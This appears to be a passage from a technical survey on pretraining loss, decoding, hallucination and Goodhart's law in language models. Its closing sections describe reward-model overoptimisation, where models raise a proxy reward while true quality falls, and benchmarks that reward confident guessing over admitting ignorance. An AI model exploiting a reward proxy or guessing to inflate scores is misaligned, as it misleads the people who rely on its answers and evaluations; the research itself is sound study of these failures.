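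After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC's science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens and appeared with two different instruction datasets. When the checkpoints were instead trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, but some of the models' language skills got worse.

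Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". The name overstates the effect, which was a 2 or 3% drop in performance. It still matters because the later checkpoint did worse despite having lower loss and higher benchmark scores as a base model.

### Progressive sensitivity

To find the cause, the team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, an effect the team calls progressive sensitivity. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer training still lowers the noisy model's loss. Later the added damage outweighs the improvement, and that loss starts to rise. With more noise, the rise starts earlier.

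They explain how this can happen with a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Let $\sigma_n$ be the strength of feature $n$, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\gamma^2$ the variance of the noise on each weight (here $\gamma$ is not the learning rate). If both layers represent every feature equally strongly, learning feature $n$ changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

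$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Learning the feature removes the network's error of $\sigma_n^2$ from missing it, but the weights the feature needs also multiply the noise, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$.

| Strength of feature | Error removed | Error added through noise | Change in the noisy network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

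Learning the weakest feature improves the network unless the network is later disturbed, in which case it makes the network worse. Like random noise, fine-tuning in this model changes only features the network has already learned, so it can damage more features in a network that has learned more. The team proves that if the new task differs enough from the old one, pretraining past a certain point always increases the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, unless something limits how far the weights can move. Such a limit delays the increase but also leaves the network worse at the new task.

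Fine-tuning the small models gave similar results. With a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining eventually raised the loss on general text after fine-tuning, and often raised the loss on the new task too. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented these increases on some tasks, but after fine-tuning on mathematics problems or program code, for example, the loss on general text still rose with very long pretraining. A model with more pretraining needs a lower learning rate during fine-tuning, and on some tasks it then does not learn enough.

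### Training length or the learning rate

The OLMo comparison is confounded because all the checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate fell steadily, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had both seen more text and trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small models by giving each one its own complete schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero. Sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens.

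*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the falling learning rate is nevertheless the main cause. The argument starts from sharpness, the opposite of flatness. Near a minimum where the loss is $hx^2/2$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta h)x$. If the sharpness $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and training leaves the region. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore keeps the network out of regions with sharpness above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows sharpness up to 200. This theory covers plain gradient descent, and nobody has proved that it applies to the optimisers used for language models.

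The best evidence comes from SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. The estimated sharpness of both models stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the amount that fine-tuning made the model forget also jumped at that point. If training on more tokens were enough to make a model fragile, sharpness and forgetting should have risen throughout the constant phase. The result also fits Yano and colleagues' finding that their constant-rate models were flatter.

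This account does not easily explain the small models of Springer and colleagues, because the learning rate ended at zero in all of them. A possible explanation is that a longer schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, giving the network more time to move into sharp regions. Rofin and colleagues claim only that the number of tokens is not the whole cause. Most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and they acknowledge that their evidence linking learning rate to sharpness is correlational.

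*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable under fine-tuning, so that small disturbances led to quite different final networks. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead changed only the transition to fine-tuning. Two methods reduced the harm from long pretraining while keeping instruction following strong: moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, and mixing some pretraining text into the instruction data. The harm therefore comes partly from how developers fine-tune, and they can reduce it without giving up the extra pretraining.

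Springer and colleagues did not see overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because the run was too short. That is about 430 tokens per weight, whereas the smaller model began to decline at about 2,500. If this ratio sets the threshold, which is an open question, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens.

### What each side holds fixed

The studies that support the loss as a proxy and those that challenge it mostly ask different questions.

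| Study | Held fixed | Varied | When the researchers tested the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Pretraining data | Size, architecture, optimiser settings | Before fine-tuning |
| Qin and colleagues | Source corpus | Size, amount of text, repetition, paraphrase | Before fine-tuning |
| Lourie and colleagues | Set of tasks | Size, pretraining data, text for measuring loss | Before fine-tuning |
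| Han and colleagues | Data and size | Weight decay | After fine-tuning |
| Yano and colleagues | Data and size | Learning-rate schedule | After fine-tuning |
| Springer and colleagues | Source of data and size | Amount of text | Before and after fine-tuning |

Loss measures how well a model predicts with its present weights, so it is a good guide to what the model can do with those weights but a poorer guide to what happens when somebody changes them. This is why two groups could both vary the learning-rate schedule and reach different conclusions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the schedule hardly affected the relationship between loss and test results, while Yano and colleagues found that it affected the fine-tuned model. The studies' settings also differed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1, far below the values of 0.5 and 1.0 between which Han and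 colleagues found most of their disagreements.

Loss is also a better guide to usefulness when the models being compared differ widely in loss. Models with 14 million and 600 million weights differ so much that almost any sensible test will put them in the right order, but a developer choosing between two schedules for one model is comparing losses that may differ by a hundredth. Among the 8-billion-weight models of Yano and colleagues, even before fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss scored 1.8 points lower on benchmarks than the best model, whose loss was only 0.014 higher.

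Lower pretraining loss can still go with better performance after further training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, then trained them by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Pretraining loss predicted how well the models played afterwards. In a language model with a billion weights, longer pretraining on mathematical text, from 10 to 200 billion tokens, also led to better results after reinforcement learning. That is at most 200 tokens per weight, well below the level at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

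For developers who plan to fine-tune, Yano and colleagues recommend judging pretraining settings by the final model's performance, because picking the best model at each stage does not necessarily produce the best final model. A trial fine-tuning run on each candidate takes little compute compared with pretraining, and it would have favoured the earlier OLMo checkpoint.

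## Probable text, good text and true text

Next-token training teaches a language model to estimate how probable a text is. People then use the model to get text that is good and true. This often works, because most of the text people write makes sense and much of it is accurate. But the most probable texts can be bad, and a false statement can be as probable as a true one.

### Searching for the most probable text

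Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. If more probable text were always better, the ideal procedure would find the mode, the single most probable output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so programs use shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, such as ten, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the ten most probable results.

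Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. They applied this search to a model translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

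| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Complete | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. However, when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the output to the length of the human translation, complete search scored 37.9 on about half of the test set, against 37.0 for beam search. Probability was therefore a reasonable guide for choosing among translations of the right length, but not for choosing the length.

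In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, continue 5,000 web texts. The table gives the perplexity of each kind of text (how hard it is for the model to predict) and the share of passages that ended in a loop.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
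|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Each repetition of a phrase raised the probability GPT-2 assigned to repeating it again, which made loops self-sustaining. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious.

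In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the quality of text depends on its probability. They asked 146 people to rate 100 continuations by GPT-2, all 30 tokens long so that length could not affect the result. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For example, a sensible continuation of a football report had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 copied the report's opening sentence. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples had a log-probability above the turning point, so over the range that sampling normally reaches, higher probability went with better text.

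### Why the most probable sequence can be untypical

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to illustrate the problem. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it.

| | 100 heads | 60 heads and 40 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one such sequence | $6.5\times10^{-23}$ | $5.9\times10^{-30}$ |
| Number of such sequences | 1 | $1.4\times10^{28}$ |
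| Total probability | $6.5\times10^{-23}$ | 8% |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with a mix of heads and tails that the number of heads in 100 flips falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

Information theory describes the sequences we should expect as the typical set. For $N$ flips, it contains every sequence that satisfies

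$$\left|-\frac1N\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_N)-H\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of one flip and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The entropy of this coin is 0.97 bits, but 100 heads carries only 0.74 bits per flip, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the most probable sequence is not typical. The perplexities for GPT-2 show a similar gap. Human text carried about 3.6 bits per token and greedy text about 0.6. The comparison is loose, because the formal definition assumes a process whose statistics stay constant over time.

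An empty translation is a bad translation, whereas a run of a hundred heads is only unusual. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain how a model's most probable text can be bad even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper could have any of $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten faulty texts, such as an empty one. Each faulty text then has a probability of $10^{-13}$, and each good abstract about $10^{-30}$. A perfect model therefore ranks the faulty texts first, though sampling from it would produce one only once in a trillion attempts.

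If this explanation is right, bad modes should be most common when many good answers exist. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of the model fine-tuned on full responses, the mode was empty for 16% and 7.7%. In a translation model and a story model, the most probable text of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length allowed a complete sentence. The researchers could test this only for texts of up to 12 tokens.

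Sampling is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. If each word in a set of 100-word stories has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a perfect model's samples will average ten mistakes each, and only about one in 38,000 will have none. The mode, which is the single most probable story, will have no mistakes.

### Whether to blame the model or the decoding rule

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that a bad mode is weak evidence about the model's quality. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. Random samples from these models matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search outputs matched them less closely. The empty translation was rare. When it appeared at all among 1,000 samples for a sentence, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

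They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the output that is most similar on average to everything else the model might have produced. Given samples $y_1,\dots,y_S$ and a measure of similarity $u$, it picks the sample $h$ with the highest value of

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}u(y_s,h).$$

Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 20% and each of five good paraphrases 16%. Let the similarity be 1 between identical texts, 0.7 between two different paraphrases, and 0 between a paraphrase and the empty text. The empty translation is the mode, but its expected similarity to a text sampled from the model is only 0.2, while each paraphrase scores $0.16+4\times0.16\times0.7\approx0.61$. Each paraphrase scores higher despite being less probable because its similarity to the other four counts towards its score.

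With 30 samples per sentence, the method had a METEOR score of 26.0 on new kinds of text in Nepali and Sinhala, against 24.3 for beam search. For German, it scored 34.4, against 37.1 for beam search. METEOR is another measure of overlap with human translations. It was also the similarity measure $u$, which gave the method an advantage. The method also requires someone to supply a measure of how similar two texts are, so probability is no longer the only proxy for quality.

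Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that training with the likelihood objective leads models to give too much probability to repetition and common words. They added a loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Beam search then produced less repetitive text, while perplexity stayed about the same. Human judges rated this text above text produced by nucleus sampling from an ordinary model.

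The example of Yoshida and colleagues shows that a model with a bad mode isn't necessarily faulty. But GPT-2 was clearly faulty, judging by its random samples. A perfect model's samples would have the same average perplexity as human text, whereas GPT-2's had a perplexity of 22.73, against 12.38 for human text, and many were incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 giving too much total probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. Their method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%.

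This repair also excludes some of the tokens people choose, 8–18% of them under common cut-offs, according to a finding cited in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026). The original paper, *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), proposes this as one reason why software can tell machine text from human text.

### What holds for recent models

Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on competition mathematics at different temperatures. Temperature is a decoding setting where 0 means greedy decoding and 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses,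 and a model from the same family with 32 billion weights looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it had learned to imitate looped in 4%.

Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning, because a student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct, it minimises its loss by giving each step a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Greedy decoding then chooses the restatement every time. A higher temperature breaks the loop but doesn't correct the learning error, and the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's. Model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and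 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

Other recent results favour probable text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that aims to sample whole answers in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1. At $\alpha=4$, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Without further training, the method matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

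Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such methods do not reach the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computing. A simple procedure that repeatedly kept the most probable partial answers reproduced most of the gains. When they trained models to match the distribution more faithfully, the improvements were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. Choosing probable answers can evidently help with reasoning, but matching the intended distribution more closely does not reliably help more.

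*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) gives the clearest account of when probability correlates with correctness. It compares eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models with up to 8 billion weights.

| Comparison | Does higher probability go with correct answers? |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one benchmark | Usually, especially in mathematics and after fine-tuning |
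| Several answers to one question | On average no, except slightly in mathematics |
| Different settings of one decoding method | Not reliably |
| Different decoding methods | Not reliably |

A likely reason the top two rows differ is that questions vary in difficulty. A model tends to give probable, correct answers to easy questions and improbable, wrong ones to hard questions. Probability can then show which questions the model handles well without showing which of its answers to a hard question is right. Consistent with this, when Zenn and Geiping sampled several answers at low temperature and took a vote, counting every answer equally usually worked better than weighting answers by probability. Most of their tests excluded long chains of thought.

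### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Better decoding can't supply a fact the model never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some of these errors even if every training text is true. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$.

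The proof turns the model into a classifier. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn at random from $E$. It accepts a text as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the cases (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

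Here $\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces accepted texts and how often they occur in the training distribution, which is one kind of miscalibration.

The inequality takes only a few steps to derive. Because each kind of test case makes up half of the total,

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=\big(1-p(A)\big)+\frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}.$$

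The last term counts accepted errors. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so the term is at most $\hat p(E\cap A)$. The term in brackets covers rejected valid texts and is at most $1-\hat p(A)+\delta$. Here $1-\hat p(A)$ is the probability the model gives to all rejected texts, both errors and valid texts. The valid ones have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, so at most $|V|/|E|$ together. Adding the bounds gives $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}\le\text{err}+|V|/|E|+\delta$, which is the inequality rearranged.

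Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of $n$ people it knows nothing about, and it gives all 365 dates the same probability for each person. There are $n$ valid statements and $364n$ errors. Every statement has probability $1/(365n)$, just below the threshold of $1/(364n)$, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. Since $\delta=0$, the bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

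A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because it overproduces a response that is rare in the training text. Pretraining discourages this. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the absolute slope of the cross-entropy loss as one scales all the probabilities above the threshold together. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling them in one direction would lower the loss, so a model that can make this change should end training with a small $\delta$.

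Calibration alone doesn't force errors, since a model that matched the training distribution exactly would be calibrated and never wrong. The bound applies when a model can't learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones, as with birthdays it has never seen.

### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the number of such unseen facts from those that appear once. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings were of species seen only once, roughly one in five future sightings will be of a new species. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

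The full theorem is more cautious. For $N$ training examples and a share $\text{sr}$ of facts that appear once, it guarantees with 99% probability that

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays with $\text{sr}=0.2$ and $\delta=0$, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

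The theorem assumes that facts follow no pattern, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. In their earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that this gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to publications. Such errors need other explanations. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

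### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. A program could answer only the questions covered by its database or calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Further training can likewise teach a language model to abstain, but the model then loses the calibration that pretraining produced.

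"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to benchmarks. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If a model is correct with probability $c$, its expected score from answering is

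$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $c>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. Answering with 80% confidence then loses 1 point on average, while answering with 95% confidence gains half a point.

This part of the argument has weaker support than the theorem about pretraining. The arithmetic proves that guessing raises a benchmark score, but it doesn't establish how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from developers pursuing such scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is and the many ways to express partial uncertainty.

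### Follow-up work in 2026

*Innovation* (2026) adds new lower bounds on the hallucination rate to those of Kalai and Vempala. It also makes clear that the earlier result assumes that true statements are rare among the possible ones and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Under these conditions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the probability of facts missing from its training data. If some unseen statements are much more plausible than others, a model can do better than blind guessing, and the formula no longer applies as it stands.

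*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) compares the statistical argument with a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues' database program does not contradict that proof if abstaining counts as a failure to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale* contrasts both results with evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can evaluate their own answers, but adds that users do not see these internal probabilities unless the model expresses them.

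Zenn and Geiping found that probability was associated with correctness more consistently in fine-tuned models than in pretrained ones, although researchers usually expect fine-tuning to make calibration worse. This doesn't refute the theorem, because $\delta$ compares only the total probability of one set of texts. The model that gave every birthday the same probability had a $\delta$ of zero, even though its probabilities didn't indicate which date was right.

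## How far the cases fit Goodhart's law

A complete search finds translations that are more probable under the model than those beam search finds, but far worse. Researchers often attribute such reversals to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording covers failures with quite different causes, and it fits some failures of self-supervised proxies badly.

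### The four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a proxy and its goal to collapse. They distinguish four variants.

In regressional Goodhart, anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average but are unlikely to be the best players.

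In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The relationship may have been a simplification, as when a curve looks straight over the range people have observed. Or the extreme cases may follow different rules. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage.

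Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can alter test scores without teaching students anything. Rescaling an encoder's coordinates to raise its RankMe score is a similar case.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own goals. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. None of the cases in self-supervised learning seems to need this explanation.

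### Selection when errors are normal

The simplest model of the law is regressional. Every option has a goal value $G$ and an error $\xi$, which are independent, and people see only the proxy $M=G+\xi$. Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ both follow a standard normal distribution, and that an option has a proxy score of 4. Its goal value could be 4 with no error, or 0 with an error of 4, but both require one very unusual number. The most likely explanation is two moderately unusual numbers, 2 and 2. If both averages are zero, the general formula is

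$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

If the goal and the error have equal variances, a score of 4 therefore predicts a goal of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, the same score predicts a goal of only 1. High scores overstate the goal on average, but a higher score always predicts a higher goal.

| Options kept | Average proxy | Average goal | Correlation of proxy and goal among them |
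|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% by proxy | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

Strathern's sentence is true here in one sense, because the proxy becomes worse at ranking the options that remain after selection. Their proxy scores are similar, so most of the differences in their goal values are due to chance. But stricter selection still improves the average goal value.

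El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors the correlation between the measure and the goal approaches zero extremely slowly. They call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it does harm. Whether the law is weak or strong depends on how common very large errors are.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In one of their examples, the goal is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. With the density $e^{-x}$ for the error, the relative probability of a goal $g$, given a proxy score $m$ above 1, is

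$$e^{-(m-g)}=e^{-m}e^{g}.$$

The factor $e^{-m}$ is the same for every $g$, so the score no longer affects the prediction. The expected goal rises to 0.58 at a score of 1, and selecting for higher scores neither raises nor lowers it.

Errors with a heavier tail than this can make it harmful. Suppose half the options are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of −1. The error is zero 99% of the time and at least 10 otherwise. For any $x \ge 10$, the probability that the error is at least $x$ is $1/x^2$.

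| Lowest proxy score accepted | Share of options kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.0025% | 0.01 |

Suppose good options are worth 1, bad options are worth −1, and each option's score is its worth plus an independent error that is usually small but occasionally huge. A little selection for higher scores removes almost all the bad options. But to score 200, a good option needs an error of 199 and a bad one needs an error of 201. These errors are almost equally likely, so selecting options that score 200 barely favours the good ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens whenever an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal. They also prove that selection can raise the expected value of the goal indefinitely if the error is very light-tailed and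 the goal has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, drawn from their results on heavy tails, is that a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99 may become counterproductive once people keep less than the top 14% of options. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Still, the online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that an error independent of the goal can't make selection worse than a random choice. An option with goal $g$ passes a threshold $t$ if its error is at least $t-g$, and a higher $g$ never makes that less likely. Such an error can only make selection worse than milder selection would be. If the error depends on the goal, selection can do worse than random. For instance, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected goal can fall without limit if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

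*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds a benign regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. It argues that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. It also argues that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. The underlying theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Uncertainty about how heavy the tails are is a good reason to measure how well the goal is met as optimisation proceeds, but a weaker reason to expect performance on the goal to fall.

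### Reward models

The standard picture of over-optimisation comes from a later stage of language model training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because checking against real people at every stage would be expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against these proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

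They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. They measured how far each method had moved the language model by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

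where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score goes on rising. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

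Gold scores were better when the proxy was larger or was trained on more comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence from the original model. Penalising this divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping optimisation early.

Normally distributed, independent errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the curves mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

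Heavy tails are another candidate, and Kwa and colleagues show that, in theory, they would also make the penalty on divergence ineffective. Suppose that a language model's answers have the same errors as in the earlier example, where an error has a probability of $1/x^2$ of being at least $x$. Raising the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 2 to the average reward and increases the divergence by 0.006 nats. Getting the same increase in reward from errors above 100,000 requires only 0.0001 nats. Some model can therefore obtain an enormous reward without being any more useful, however small the permitted divergence.

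But when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If Gao and colleagues' proxies were also light-tailed, the gold score must have fallen because of errors that depended on the answers, as in the example of length. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a similar objection to the whole selection model. People usually worry about proxies that work in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones, and those failures don't behave like independent noise.

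### What later work changed

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. The formula's errors were half those of a quadratic curve. The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In one medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

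Maximising a proxy does not always make the intended goal improve and then decline, though. If a proxy scores every answer exactly 5 points too high, it still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular curve. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the goal may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

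Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $C$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln C,\,K)}.$$
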